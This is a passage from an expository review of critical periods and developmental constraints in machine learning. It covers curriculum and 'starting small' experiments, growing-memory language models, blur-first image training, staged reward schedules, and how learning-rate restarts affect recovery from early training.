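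Adrien Baranes and Oudeyer let a robot's progress control how quickly its temporary limits loosened. They drew on myelination, the growth of the fatty coating that speeds up signals along nerve fibres. In their model, an arm learned to reach while limits on its movements and senses gradually loosened. Looser limits gave the arm new goals to practise, and its progress on those goals determined when the limits loosened again.

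A progress rule has to distinguish a robot that has finished learning from one that is stuck. In the table, waving an arm and watching static both score zero, although the robot has mastered the first and can never master the second. A designer who wants to lift a limit only after mastery therefore needs to check the size of the error as well as its rate of change.

The formula also works badly when a robot forgets a skill. Suppose that while the robot practises stacking, its average error at pushing the ball rises from 0.10 to 0.30. Its learning progress with the ball is now −0.20, the lowest score of all, so a robot that picks the highest score will avoid the ball just when it needs practice. The designer can correct this by ranking activities by the size of the change in error, ignoring its sign. The robot then returns to skills it is losing as well as those it is gaining.

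### When the controller itself grows

An animal has to act while its nervous system is still growing. In *Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development*, Fehrman, Morra and Naumann (2026) studied this problem with simulated agents. A connectome is the full set of connections in a nervous system. A network of artificial neurons steered the agents in two tasks, following a moving pattern of stripes and moving towards a light.

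The networks came in two layouts. One, inspired by a fish's visual system, grew from 80 to 164 neurons between its sensors and motors, and the other, a ring, grew from 20 to 296. As the networks aged, existing neurons also moved and began to respond faster, and the eyes gained cells. Fehrman and colleagues used a small generator network to set the connections. It took the positions of two neurons and calculated the strength of the connection between them, so one generator could wire a network of any age.

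Fehrman and colleagues produced the generators by simulated evolution. The computer scored many candidates on the task, made altered versions of the better ones, and repeated this for 200 generations. Some generators trained only on the youngest network and some only on the oldest. Others trained on three, five or fifteen evenly spaced ages, and these also received the network's age as an input. The team ran evolution five times for each of these five conditions on every combination of layout and task, then tested the resulting generators at eleven ages.

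Generators optimised at one age generally failed at others. In the fish layout, a controller from the youngest-age condition mostly ignored changes in the stripes' direction at ages it had not trained on, while one from the oldest-age condition often turned continuously. Generators optimised at several ages performed much more evenly, including at ages between those used in training, and three training ages were often enough. In the ring layout, all five runs with three ages followed stripes steadily, but results for seeking light were less steady.

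The training scores did not reveal these failures. The generators trained on the oldest network scored highest in every combination of layout and task, probably because that network had the most neurons, but they performed poorly at earlier ages. A trainer who tests only the finished agent could easily miss such a weakness.

Fehrman and colleagues also looked for the cause of the failures by removing the neurons that appeared during growth and letting everything else develop as usual. Controllers from the youngest-age condition still failed, so the new neurons could not be the only cause. The movement of the original neurons and the change in their response speed were enough to disrupt the behaviour. In the controllers that stayed reliable, the wiring changed a great deal with age, and it changed differently in different controllers, so counting the surviving connections is a poor way to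 measure whether a skill has persisted.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement in the multi-age conditions came from giving the generator the network's age as an input. Generators in these conditions also trained on several ages, and no condition combined several ages with a generator that lacked the age input. Age affected the wiring in 58 of the 60 multi-age runs, so the evolved generators used the input in nearly all of them.

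The study also provides little evidence about whether early learning lasts. Evolution scored each multi-age generator on all its training ages together, and the network's age stayed fixed during a trial, so no agent had to retain a skill it learned when young while learning something else. The result applies to a designer who can prepare a controller for a range of bodies in advance. That designer should test the controller at several points in the range, because success at either end doesn't reliably predict success in the middle.

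### What the designer has to choose

The designer first decides what to restrict. Besides turning off a sensor or locking a joint, the designer can limit how the robot represents the world, as *DREAM Architecture* does. A robot that learns by reward needs a state space, the set of situations it can tell apart, and an action space, the set of actions it can choose from. A small space with a few clear options makes learning fast but rules out tasks that depend on anything it leaves out. Raw camera images and motor signals rule out very little, but learning from them takes a lot of data. Random movement is a poor source of that data because an arm moving at random rarely touches an object.

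DREAM starts with state and action spaces that the designers supply and uses them to collect more useful experience. The robot works in three loops. The fastest carries out a behaviour it already knows, a slower one learns new behaviours within the current spaces, and the slowest builds new spaces. With enough experience, the robot can build new spaces from raw signals and may no longer need the designers' spaces, so these are a temporary limit. Separate modules handle the different parts of this process, each with a defined input and output, so engineers can develop them in parallel.

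Researchers can time the release of a constraint by the calendar, by saturation or by progress. Shaw and Lee (2016), in *Emergence of stages for the development of body schemas*, tried schedules that matched the humanoid robot iCub to the timelines of infant development. Such a schedule is useful for studying infants, because researchers can check whether the same limits produce the same behaviour. It is a weaker guide to training robots, because an infant's timetable depends partly on muscles and nerves that a robot does not have, and a robot that learns a skill faster than an infant would gain nothing by waiting.

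Constraints can be lifted partially or temporarily. *Infants and iCubs*, by Law, Lee and colleagues, describes a system in which meeting a saturation criterion can either ease a constraint or remove it. The order of the stages isn't fixed, and the robot may return to an earlier stage when gaps in its experience prevent it from learning an action. Lungarella and Berthouze's swinging robot returned because of an outside disturbance. To allow for both kinds of return, a designer needs rules for lifting and reinstating constraints, and a way to tell when performance has fallen far enough to justify reinstating them.

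The stages are the hardest thing to choose. *DREAM Architecture* lists the ordering of knowledge and tasks among the open challenges for a robot that meets several tasks, and the continual-learning review cited earlier found useful stages hard to define for changing surroundings. To order skills usefully, a designer has to know which ones later tasks will need. Lee's group could order the skills for an arm above a table because every later skill depended on knowing the arm's reach. DREAM's designers want a robot to learn tasks they did not foresee, so they can't know in advance which early skills those tasks will need.

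## Do artificial learners do better when they start with limited abilities or easier data?

Lee's group showed that a robot can learn while its restrictions are removed one at a time, but this doesn't establish that it learns better that way. Comparisons with unrestricted learners are easy to run in small neural networks. The longest-running dispute over such comparisons concerns Newport's idea that a small memory helps a child learn language.

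In *Learning and development in neural networks*, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman (1993) trained a network to predict the next word in sentences from an invented language. The language had about two dozen words and a few rules taken from English. Nouns and verbs had to agree in number, some verbs needed an object while others could not take one, and a noun could have a relative clause, which could contain another. In "boys who chase dogs see girls", the network can predict "see" rather than "sees" only if it retains some trace of the plural "boys" across the next three words. The network received each word as an arbitrary code that did not mark it as a noun or a verb.

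Elman used a simple recurrent network, which processes one word at a time. After each word, the network copies the activity of its 70 hidden units (those between input and output) into a set of context units, which provide extra input with the next word. The context units are the network's working memory because they hold its only record of the sentence so far.

### Two ways of starting small

When the network trained on the full language from the start, it failed even on its training sentences. It sometimes made the main verb agree with its subject across several clauses but got a much closer pair wrong, as in "girl chase".

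Elman then trained the network in five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences that it went through five times. The share of complex sentences, meaning those with a relative clause, rose from zero in the first phase to 25%, 50%, 75% and finally 100%. This time the network learned the language and could also handle sentences it hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.852 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match between the predicted and actual probabilities of each next word.

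Elman pointed out that children don't get such a sequence, because they hear all kinds of adult sentences from the beginning. So he tried limiting the network's memory instead. He trained it on the full language throughout, but in the first phase he wiped its context units after every third or fourth word. The gap between wipes grew to four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and in the last phase he stopped wiping them. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five. After that the network learned quickly, and it ended up as good as the one trained on staged data.

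His explanation covers both results. A network with a three-word memory can't link "boys" to "see" across a clause, so long sentences are mostly noise to it, and it learns only from simple sentences and short fragments. From these it can learn to distinguish nouns from verbs, singular from plural, and different kinds of verb. Later changes have to build on those distinctions, which rules out many wrong solutions. A network exposed to everything at once may instead get stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights from which every small step increases the loss, although much better settings exist elsewhere.

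According to Elman, starting small improves a network's final performance, and the improvement lasted into the final phase, when the network had its full memory and the full language. Starting small did not speed up learning. The network that started with limited memory needed more training than the one given data in stages.

### A replication that went the other way

Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the staged-data result. They used the same kind of network and nearly the same grammar, but added restrictions based on meaning. For example, anyone could walk, but only a human could walk something else, and only a dog could be walked. They made five versions of the language, which differed in how often a relative clause followed these restrictions for the noun it described, from never to always. A sixth version had only number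 agreement, much like Elman's language.

For each version, they trained 20 networks on staged data and 20 on the hard data from the start, 240 in all. Every network made 26 passes, each through a set of 10,000 sentences. The unstaged networks made all 26 on the hard set, in which 75% of the sentences were complex. The staged networks made five passes on each of three easier sets, with 0%, 25% and 50% complex sentences, and the remaining 11 on the hard set.

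Starting small did not give better results in any version. Overall, the unstaged networks made smaller errors, and their advantage was larger when relative clauses always followed the meaning restrictions than when they never did. Rohde and Plaut describe the unstaged networks as nearly perfect on sentences with up to one relative clause, quite good with two, and considerably worse beyond that.

The two schedules were equally long but used different data. The test used sentences like those in the hardest set, which the staged networks had seen less than half as often as the other networks had. The experiment therefore shows that a pass through simple sentences helped less than another pass through the hardest set. Trainers face that choice when they can only do a fixed amount of training, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of order.

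Rohde and Plaut argue that their unstaged network succeeded where Elman's failed partly because recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first and extend them step by step, without a trainer arranging it. In a language with meaning, the words inside a relative clause also give hints about the noun outside it, which help the network carry information across the clause. Training on simple sentences first, on the other hand, lets the network form representations that it must later rebuild. But meaning can't fully explain the results, because starting small was particularly harmful in the version of the language without meaning.

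The training settings probably mattered more. Elman's initial weights were between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut's were between −1 and 1. A single weight of 0.001 moves a hidden unit's output from 0.5 to only 0.50025, so at first every word has almost the same effect on the network's memory. When Rohde and Plaut reran the agreement-only language with settings close to Elman's, the error was 0.088 for the unstaged networks and 0.107 for the staged ones. With their own settings, it was 0.0042. The error was therefore more than 20 times higher with settings close to Elman's, whether or not the training was staged.

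The rerun doesn't settle everything, because it did not reproduce Elman's success with staged data, and Elman reported that he had repeated both the failure and the success with other settings, including other ranges of starting weights. Still, it raises a problem for the claim that a limited start is necessary, because a badly tuned control can make almost any help look essential.

Rohde and Plaut did find one language where starting small helped. They removed every dependency between the main clause and the relative clause, even number agreement, and made every sentence complex. The networks trained in stages then had an error of 0.064, compared with 0.105 for the others. In this language, a network has to remember the main subject while it reads words unrelated to it, and starting with simple sentences gives it a chance to learn what to remember. Rohde and Plaut consider such cases unlike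 natural language.

The 1997 experiments did not directly test limited memory. Rohde and Plaut expected it not to help, partly because they understood Elman to have found it less effective than staged data. Elman's 1993 article, however, reports that the two methods led to equal final performance, though limited memory required a longer first phase. *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), a fuller study of both methods, concludes that neither simple input nor limited memory is necessary, and that both hinder learning as the language becomes more like English.

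### When easy examples teach the wrong rule

Elman himself knew of problems where starting small is disastrous. His example is the "exclusive or" rule, which takes two inputs and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match:

| Inputs | Exclusive or | Ordinary "or" |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |

If a trainer holds back the last row until late in training, the network learns ordinary "or", because the first three rows fit that rule just as well. According to Elman, the network typically can't change its weights enough to accommodate the last row when it arrives.

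In his grammar, simple sentences obey the same agreement rules as complex ones, so whatever the network learns from the simple sentences remains true for the complex ones. In the table, the first three rows support a rule that the fourth row contradicts. A trainer who plans to start with easy examples has to know whether later examples will contradict what the early ones teach, and can't find this out by sorting the examples by difficulty.

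Elman's staged data is an early case of what machine-learning researchers call curriculum learning, also the title of a 2009 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *On the Importance of Critical Period in Multi-stage Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) summarises supporters' claims since 2009 that moving from easy to hard speeds up training and improves the final result. Bengio and colleagues' theoretical argument is that a curriculum acts like a preliminary round of training without labels. Researchers have since widened the term to cover any planned sequence of training conditions, including from hard to easy.

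### A language model whose memory grows

Mita, Yoshida and Oseki (2025) tried Elman's second method on a modern design three decades later, in *Developmentally-plausible Working Memory Shapes a Critical Period for Language Acquisition*. They trained small versions of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on about five million words of speech to children aged one to six. Every model made ten passes, or epochs, through the same text, so only the memory limit differed.

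A model of this kind has no context units to wipe. For each word it reads, it gives every earlier word a score and draws most on the words that score highest, a process called attention. Mita and colleagues limited memory by taking points off distant words:

adjusted score = original score − slope × distance

A steep slope confines the model to nearby words. The slope shrank by the same proportion after each epoch, so memory grew quickly at first and then levelled off, as human working memory does between early childhood and adolescence. In a hypothetical example where the slope starts at 1 and halves each epoch, a word ten places back loses 10 points from its attention score at first and only 1.25 after three epochs. Attention depends on the exponential of the score, so the first penalty divides that word's weight by about 22,000 and the second by about 3.5.

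The test measured how often a model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Guessing would score 50%. The model with the growing memory scored 62.2%, against 56.5% for a model with full memory throughout. A model with a fixed memory limit scored 56.8%, barely better than full memory. When memory grew at a constant rate, the score was 61.6%. That is only 0.6 points below the best result, a small gap for averages of three runs, so growth seems to matter more than its exact curve.

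The overall scores hide large gains and large losses:

| Type of grammar tested | Full memory throughout | Growing memory |
|---|---|---|
| Case (as in "he" and "him") | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Words like "any" and "ever" | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| Gaps left by moved phrases | 72.1% | 93.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 49.7% | 50.0% |
| Ellipsis (words left out because they are understood) | 73.3% | 43.1% |

Subject–verb agreement was central to Elman's language, but here both models were only guessing at it. The growing memory made the model much worse at ellipsis. Mita and colleagues suggest that such sentences need a long memory from early in training, because the reader must recover the missing words from the previous clause. The memory limit loosened over the ten epochs, but the model was still worse at ellipsis at the end, so the temporary limit had a lasting drawback as well as benefits.

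After one epoch, the models with a full or fixed memory were ahead, but by the tenth, the model with the growing memory had overtaken them in several categories. Nobody trained the models further once the memory had grown, so it's unknown whether the lead, or the loss on ellipsis, would have lasted.

Mita and colleagues also reversed the schedule, starting with a nearly full memory and shrinking it. This model scored 56.5%, which they take as evidence that the benefit comes from memory growth. But in all 13 categories it scored within 0.2 points of the model with full memory throughout, which suggests that shrinking the memory had almost no effect. This result fits the view that a memory limit matters mainly when it comes early, but it is not evidence that a shrinking memory does harm.

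The models' internal representations provide similar evidence. For sentences with gaps, Mita and colleagues measured how far these representations moved between the fifth and tenth epochs. The distance was 28.5 with full memory and 70.6 with growing memory. The researchers interpret the larger shift as continued learning. That may be right, but a model's representations would have to shift somewhat anyway if its attention rule changed every epoch.

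They repeated the main experiment on 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia to check that the effect did not depend on how adults talk to children. The growing memory again scored higher, at 59.1% against 54.7% for the fixed limit. When they sorted the Wikipedia sentences by length, nearly all the benefit came with training sentences of 11 to 50 words, where the growing memory scored 58.7% against 47.0%. With sentences of five to ten words it scored slightly lower than the fixed limit. With sentences of more than 50 words it scored a few points higher, but both models were below 50%.

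These results are good evidence that a growing memory can improve what a small model learns from a small body of text. They don't overturn the work of Rohde and Plaut, who asked whether a limit is necessary. The control, a model with full memory, scored only 6.5 points above guessing on the children's speech, so other changes, such as more text or a larger model, might also improve it considerably. Mita and colleagues say it remains unclear how their method would affect large language models.

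### Blurred images first

A sensory limit removes detail from every example, rather than shortening the stretch of input that a learner can connect. Vogelsang and colleagues tested such a limit in simulations they ran to support their account of children who gained sight late. Networks trained without degraded early images developed difficulties like the children's, while those trained on a sequence modelled on infancy formed more robust representations and generalised better. The researchers report comparable results for hearing.

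A blurred photograph of a cat, for example, keeps the outline but loses the fur, so a network that starts with such pictures has to rely on outlines. If it keeps using them once the images sharpen, it has a better chance of recognizing a drawing of a cat or a cat in fog. The benefit then outlasts the early limit, as the developmental argument requires. The same start would probably be a handicap if the task were to tell apart two fabrics that differ only in their weave, because blurring hides the weave and can teach the network to rely on the wrong features.

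Arditi and colleagues similarly trained a reinforcement learner whose view gradually widened. According to *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, it learned faster and ended with a better policy.

### Rewards that change with age

A trainer can also change the agent's rewards in stages. Park and colleagues trained an agent to reach one of four objects in a three-dimensional maze game. In the first stage the agent got no guidance, only 10 points for reaching the right object and small penalties for choosing a wrong one or taking too long. The second stage added 5 points for coming close to the goal, and the third deducted 5 points for coming close to a wrong object. They described the stages as free exploration, guided play and games, based on how a small child's life becomes more structured.

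Three schedules began the second stage after one, two or three million steps, with the third stage following two million steps later. A fourth gave the full guidance from the start. Success rates varied widely:

| Guidance begins after | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 100% | 57% | 90% |
| 2 million steps | 100% | 78% | 83% |
| 3 million steps | 92% | 0% | 78% |
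| No delay, full guidance | at most 90.7% | 0% | failed |

The schedule with the most information from the start did worst. Points for being near a goal may teach an agent to hover there, and an agent that has already found the goal by itself may be less easily misled. But the experiment has no schedule that gives only the milder guidance from the start, and none that leaves out the guidance, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the delay and how much from avoiding early penalties. Each figure also comes from three runs, and the best delay differed between levels.

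Park and colleagues define an agent's critical period as the point at which introducing guidance makes learning converge fastest, so any set of schedules will contain one. The term means much less here than in the research on kittens, where the period ends and its effects are hard to undo. The guidance also stayed in place until the end of training, so the results can't show whether the agents would have kept their skill without it.

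In his 2026 work on evolved reward schedules, Alan Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba went further by using a search to choose the order. He gave agents a task reward plus three small bonuses. An *agency* bonus rewarded any action that changed something about the agent, such as its position. A *novelty* bonus of 1/√N rewarded the agent for entering a state for the Nth time, so it shrank with each visit. A *reactivity* bonus grew as the agent got closer to the goal. He matched these bonuses to newborns, older infants and adolescents, respectively.

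Fifteen numbers set how the weights of the bonuses rose and fell during training. A search algorithm based on simulated evolution, as in Fehrman and colleagues' study, tried out up to a dozen schedules per generation for 15 generations, training a new agent on each. Only the task reward counted towards an agent's score. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules* compares four such algorithms on two grid puzzles that involve keys and locked doors, then retrains each winning schedule from ten random starting points:

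| Reward schedule | Door puzzle | Corridor puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.668 | 0.871 |
| Best of the four evolved schedules | 0.744 | 0.902 |
| Worst of the four evolved schedules | 0.672 | 0.266 |
| Agency, then novelty, then reactivity | 0 | 0 |
| The reverse order | 0 | 0.628 |
| All three bonuses equal throughout | 0 | 0 |

Agents given bonuses in an order copied from childhood scored zero in every run on both puzzles. Agents given equal bonuses also scored zero, so the order may not be the cause. An agent can collect bonuses for moving about and staying near the goal without solving the puzzle, and solving it ends the bonuses. The schedules that did best on the corridor puzzle gave the bonuses less weight.

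The gains from evolution are uncertain too. On the door puzzle, the best schedule beat the task reward alone by 0.076, but scores within each group varied by about 0.08 to 0.14 from run to run, and there were no significance tests. Each search could also train well over a hundred agents, while the agents with only a task reward got no comparable tuning. On the corridor puzzle, the search found its best score among its first random candidates, and evolving them further did not improve it. Two of the four winning schedules then failed completely in seven of the ten retraining runs, which shows that a schedule can be overfitted to the single run used to select it.

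On both puzzles, the schedules of all four algorithms began with novelty as the strongest bonus, and none then followed the order that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba had taken from childhood.

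## Why can early training leave effects that later training does not remove?

Mita and colleagues did not train their language model further to see whether it would recover from its weakness at ellipsis. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) tested for recovery in a network trained on images. They trained it first on blurred photographs and then for a long time on sharp ones, and found that too much early blur did lasting damage.

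### When the blur ends too late

The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. To imitate a cataract, the researchers shrank each picture to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. After a chosen number of epochs on these blurred pictures, they switched to the originals and trained for another 160 epochs. Every network, including a control never trained on blurred pictures, therefore had the same amount of training on sharp ones.

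If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, final accuracy dropped severely. In the worst case the network made about three times as many errors as the control. Achille and colleagues say that no amount of further training overcomes the damage, though their main evidence for this is the 160 epochs.

They also applied blur for 40 epochs at different points in training, to separate the effect of its timing from that of its length. The blur did the most harm around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest, and had little or no effect late in training.

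Networks that started with upside-down pictures or shuffled category labels, by contrast, soon caught up with the control. Networks that started with random noise instead of pictures suffered lasting harm, but less than those that started with blur. Blurred photographs, unlike noise, contain some information about sharp ones, but the network also learns from them that fine detail does not exist. The early phase did the most harm when what the network learned was partly right, as in Elman's "exclusive or" example.

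The effect also appeared in other network designs, on handwritten digits, with a different training algorithm and with a constant learning rate. It was stronger in networks with more layers.

### A measure of how much the weights matter

Achille and colleagues looked inside the network for a sign that the window was closing. They used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a network's answers depend on the exact values of its weights. To calculate it, a program takes an image and draws an answer at random, using the network's own probabilities. It finds the gradient of the logarithm of that answer's probability, squares the gradient's length, and averages over many images and answers:

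Fisher information = average of ‖gradient of log p(answer given image)‖²

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) that a picture shows a cat. At *w* = 0 the probability is 50% and the Fisher information is 0.25. Raising *w* by 0.1 moves the probability to 52.5%. At *w* = 4 the probability is 98.2% and the Fisher information is 0.018. The same increase in *w* moves the probability only to 98.4%.

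In the image networks, Fisher information rose steeply during the first epochs, then fell as accuracy began to level off but was still slowly improving. The networks' sensitivity to temporary blurring of the images rose and fell similarly. Achille and colleagues conclude that a network first builds strong connections and then removes the redundant ones, after which it can no longer redistribute its resources.

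They found some support for this in individual layers. A network trained on sharp pictures relied mostly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of blur, a network relied on its upper layers, and its middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the pictures became sharp. If the blur ended earlier, the network partly reorganised.

The matching curves do not establish that falling Fisher information closes the window. As the one-weight example shows, Fisher information can also fall because a network has become surer of its answers. Nor does high Fisher information guarantee that a network can still adapt. The networks damaged by blur still had high values after the blur ended, which Achille and colleagues attribute to memorising labels case by case.

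### Two paths to one answer

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) studies a network simple enough to analyse with equations. A deep linear network multiplies its input by one layer of weights after another and does nothing else. It can compute only what a single layer could, but it learns differently because the gradient for each layer depends on the weights in the others. The network in the paper has two parallel paths, like two eyes, and adds their outputs.

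A minimal version has one feature to learn. Path A contributes a strength *a*, path B contributes *b*, and the correct total is 1. The error is:

e = 1 − a − b

If a path has no hidden layer, its strength *s* is a single weight, and training to reduce the squared error makes it grow at rate *e*. If it has one hidden layer, two weights *u* and *v* act in series and s = uv. The gradient for each weight contains the other, so *u* grows at rate *ve* and *v* grows at rate *ue*. The strength of the path then grows at this rate:

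rate of s = (rate of u) × v + u × (rate of v) = (v² + u²)e

When the two weights are balanced, u² and v² both equal *s*, so the rate is 2*se*. A path that is already strong therefore learns faster than a weak one.

Suppose paths A and B both start at 0.01, and the trainer blocks learning in B until A reaches 0.80. When the trainer unblocks B, the remaining error is 0.19, so A grows at a rate of 2 × 0.80 × 0.19 = 0.304 and B at 2 × 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.0038. Both grow by the same percentage, so A stays 80 times as large as B. Learning stops when they add up to 1, which leaves A at 80/81, or about 0.988, and B at 1/81, or about 0.012.

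With no hidden layer, both paths grow by the same amount rather than the same percentage. They split the remaining 0.19 equally, and each gains 0.095. With two hidden layers, the weak path is at a still greater disadvantage:

| Hidden layers in each path | Growth rate of s | Final a | Final b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | e | 0.895 | 0.105 |
| One | 2se | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Two | 3s^(4/3)e | 0.990 | 0.010 |

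Without the block, each path would have ended at 0.5. The imbalance lasts because every growth rate contains *e*, so growth stops once the error is gone. Any two strengths that add up to 1 fit equally well, and nothing pushes the network back towards an even split. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, does not restore the balance in the case with one hidden layer, because it shrinks both paths by the same percentage and leaves their ratio unchanged.

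The equations also explain why timing matters. If the trainer blocks B when both paths have already reached 0.3, A can rise only to 0.7. If both have reached 0.5, no error is left, so the block has no effect. Kleinman and colleagues saw this pattern in a larger network that had to learn features of different strengths. When they blocked one path for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block that began at epoch 400 affected only the four weakest features, which neither path had learned yet. A block that began at epoch 750 had a negligible effect.

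The blocked path could still learn once it was unblocked. In another simulation, Kleinman and colleagues permanently removed one feature from A while B was blocked. After they unblocked B, it learned only that feature, and A kept the rest. In the equations, B grows because removing A's contribution makes the error large again. The result matches a 1972 experiment in which R. W. Guillery closed one eye of an animal and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. The eye that had been closed came to serve only the damaged region.

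Such an imbalance need not affect behaviour. The two-path network always ended up giving the right outputs, however it had divided the work between its paths. An early rule could last in the same way, as long as later training produced no error that changing the rule would reduce. Training that rewards breaking the rule produces such an error, and the equations give no reason to expect the rule to survive it.

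### When later data leave room for a bad solution

Kleinman and colleagues used the task of filling in a table's missing numbers to study when an early phase harms performance. For example, a table might hold 100 viewers' ratings for 100 films, with only 2,000 of the 10,000 entries known. If every viewer's taste is a mixture of five basic patterns, a network that finds those patterns can work out the missing ratings. Mathematicians call the number of patterns the table's rank.

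The researchers trained networks on a rank-10 table, then switched to a rank-5 table for 30,000 epochs. Networks with two or three layers filled in the second table less accurately if they had spent a long time on the first, and the effect was larger with three layers. They could match the known entries while still using too many patterns. A single-layer network was unaffected, but only because it cannot work out missing entries at all. Starting with a rank-2 table or another rank-5 table did not harm three-layer networks.

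The damage disappeared when 3,000 or 4,000 entries were known. With 4,000, the network settled on exactly five patterns no matter how long it had trained on the first table. Whether later training removes an early effect therefore depends partly on how many solutions the later data rule out. When only a few entries are known, many solutions fit them, and the network stays near the one it already has.

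### Turning the learning rate back up

The learning rate is another possible explanation for the result of the blur experiment. It usually falls during training, so a network that spends longer on blurred pictures has a lower rate by the time it sees sharp ones. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment with a rate that started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch. The rate is about 0.03 after 40 epochs of blur and about 0.0014 after 140, which is roughly one-seventieth of the control's starting rate.

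With this schedule, Pawlak reproduced the drop in accuracy. He then reset the learning rate to 0.1 when training switched to sharp pictures, and the accuracy gap with the control almost closed. Higher restart rates gave better final accuracy. Resetting the rate to 0.001 after only 20 or 40 epochs of blur reduced accuracy, because the ordinary schedule would still have been at a higher rate.

Achille and colleagues had argued that a falling learning rate could not be the cause, since a critical period also appeared when they held the rate constant. But in their main image experiment with a constant rate, the rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the 0.05 at which their usual schedule began. Small steps throughout training could keep a network close to its early solution, just as small steps late in training do. Their constant-rate results show that the decline in the rate is not the only cause, but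 they don't show whether larger steps would have allowed recovery.

Restarting the learning rate restores a network's plasticity, much as dissolving perineuronal nets does in adult animals. The "closed" window in these image experiments therefore resulted mostly from the trainer's learning rate schedule, although a small gap remained after the restart.

Pawlak also tested warm-starting, in which the network trained on only 1,000 sharp pictures, 2% of the collection, before seeing all of them. This did more damage than blur, which suggests that overfitting a few examples can be worse than learning from bad ones. Restarting the learning rate closed this gap completely.

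The type of image damage also mattered. At moderate severity, changes in brightness or colour saturation had no lasting effect. Fog, snow and mild blur lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, while coarse pixels and distortions like frosted glass lowered it by more than two. Random grain was among the most harmful types at this severity, but at a much higher one it was less harmful than blur or coarse pixels. This fits the earlier finding that pure noise does less harm than blur, since heavy grain leaves little in the image to learn from.

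Restarting the learning rate also alters what the trainer wants to keep, because larger steps change everything in the network. According to Pawlak, restarting is less effective when the early damage affects only a few categories. When he corrupted the early pictures of only some categories, networks later tended to mistake sharp pictures from other categories for members of the corrupted categories. Overall accuracy can stay high even then, so a trainer who checks only the average could miss the problem.

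A trainer also needs to know when the sensitive epochs occur. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) notes that earlier studies showed critical periods occur early but gave no systematic way to identify them during training.

### Blur as a benefit

Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, contrasted the blur experiment with the idea that newborns benefit from blurred vision, which Vogelsang and colleagues had tested in simulations. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with strong blur for 13 epochs, weaker blur for 27, and mostly sharp pictures for the remaining 160. The network lost a little accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but the schedule reduced its average error by up to 8.3% on pictures degraded in ways it had not trained on, such as by noise or bad weather.

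These results conflict less with those of Achille and colleagues than they first appear to. The blur ended after 40 epochs, at about the point where serious damage began in the earlier study, and it became weaker after the first 13. The two studies also measured different things. Raj and colleagues accept that early blur reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures, but argue that the gain on degraded ones justifies this loss.

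The early phase alone was not enough to sustain the benefit. When the network moved to sharp pictures alone, its performance on blurred ones fell steeply. Raj and colleagues therefore kept mixing in the earlier levels of blur, which works out at about a fifth of the pictures in the last 160 epochs. The early phase may still have given the network a good start.

### Language models without a critical period

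People usually learn a second language less well if they start late, and adults who move abroad seldom lose their first language completely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models show the same two effects. Some theories of the human critical period hold that any good learner loses plasticity simply by learning. If that is right, the models should show both effects.

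They used two designs: GPT-2, which learns by predicting the next word, and RoBERTa, which learns by filling in hidden words. They trained each from scratch on German and English or on Finnish and English, with 600 million tokens per language. They trained some models on both languages from the start, and others for six passes through the first language and then six through the second, so exposure to each language was the same.

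The late starters did slightly better in the second language than the models that had learned both together, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also forgot nearly all of their first language. In a longer run, with eight times as much training (48 passes through each language), the two groups ended up about equally good at the second language. The late starters still lost much of the first. Models that kept training on the first language alongside the second did not lose it.

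Constantinescu and colleagues then reduced plasticity on purpose. When training on the second language began, they added elastic weight consolidation, a penalty on changing the weights that had mattered most for the first. The models kept much of their first language and learned the second less well, as people do. A strong penalty preserved the first language almost fully but nearly stopped the models from learning the second. The researchers chose a strength that left the models equally good at both.

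These results refute the claim that successful learning always produces a critical period. They are only weak evidence that the human critical period is innate, as Constantinescu and colleagues say, because people and language models differ in so many ways. The models also did worse than people on a grammar test. GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence of a pair about 75% of the time, while people agree with the test's answers 89% of the time.

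The learning rate complicates this experiment too. Following common practice, Constantinescu and colleagues restarted it when training on the second language began, and they acknowledge that this may have made the models artificially plastic. Without a matching run at a low rate, we can't tell whether the models would have shown a critical period without the restart. Their results agree with Pawlak's, since networks in both studies adapted well after a restart. Language model developers often restart the rate between training phases, as Tice and colleagues did before midtraining, so what a model learned early may have to survive a period of large weight updates.

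One result may reflect a hidden trace of the first language, like the one in adoptees who had lost Korean. After models trained first on English were switched to a second language, their scores fell further on English grammar tests than on another set of English tests, which involve some retraining in English. The retraining may have revived what the models had learned earlier, or it may have taught them enough by itself. The researchers did not compare how fast these models relearned English with how fast a model that had never been trained on English learned it, so either explanation is possible.

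### Agents that overfit their first experiences

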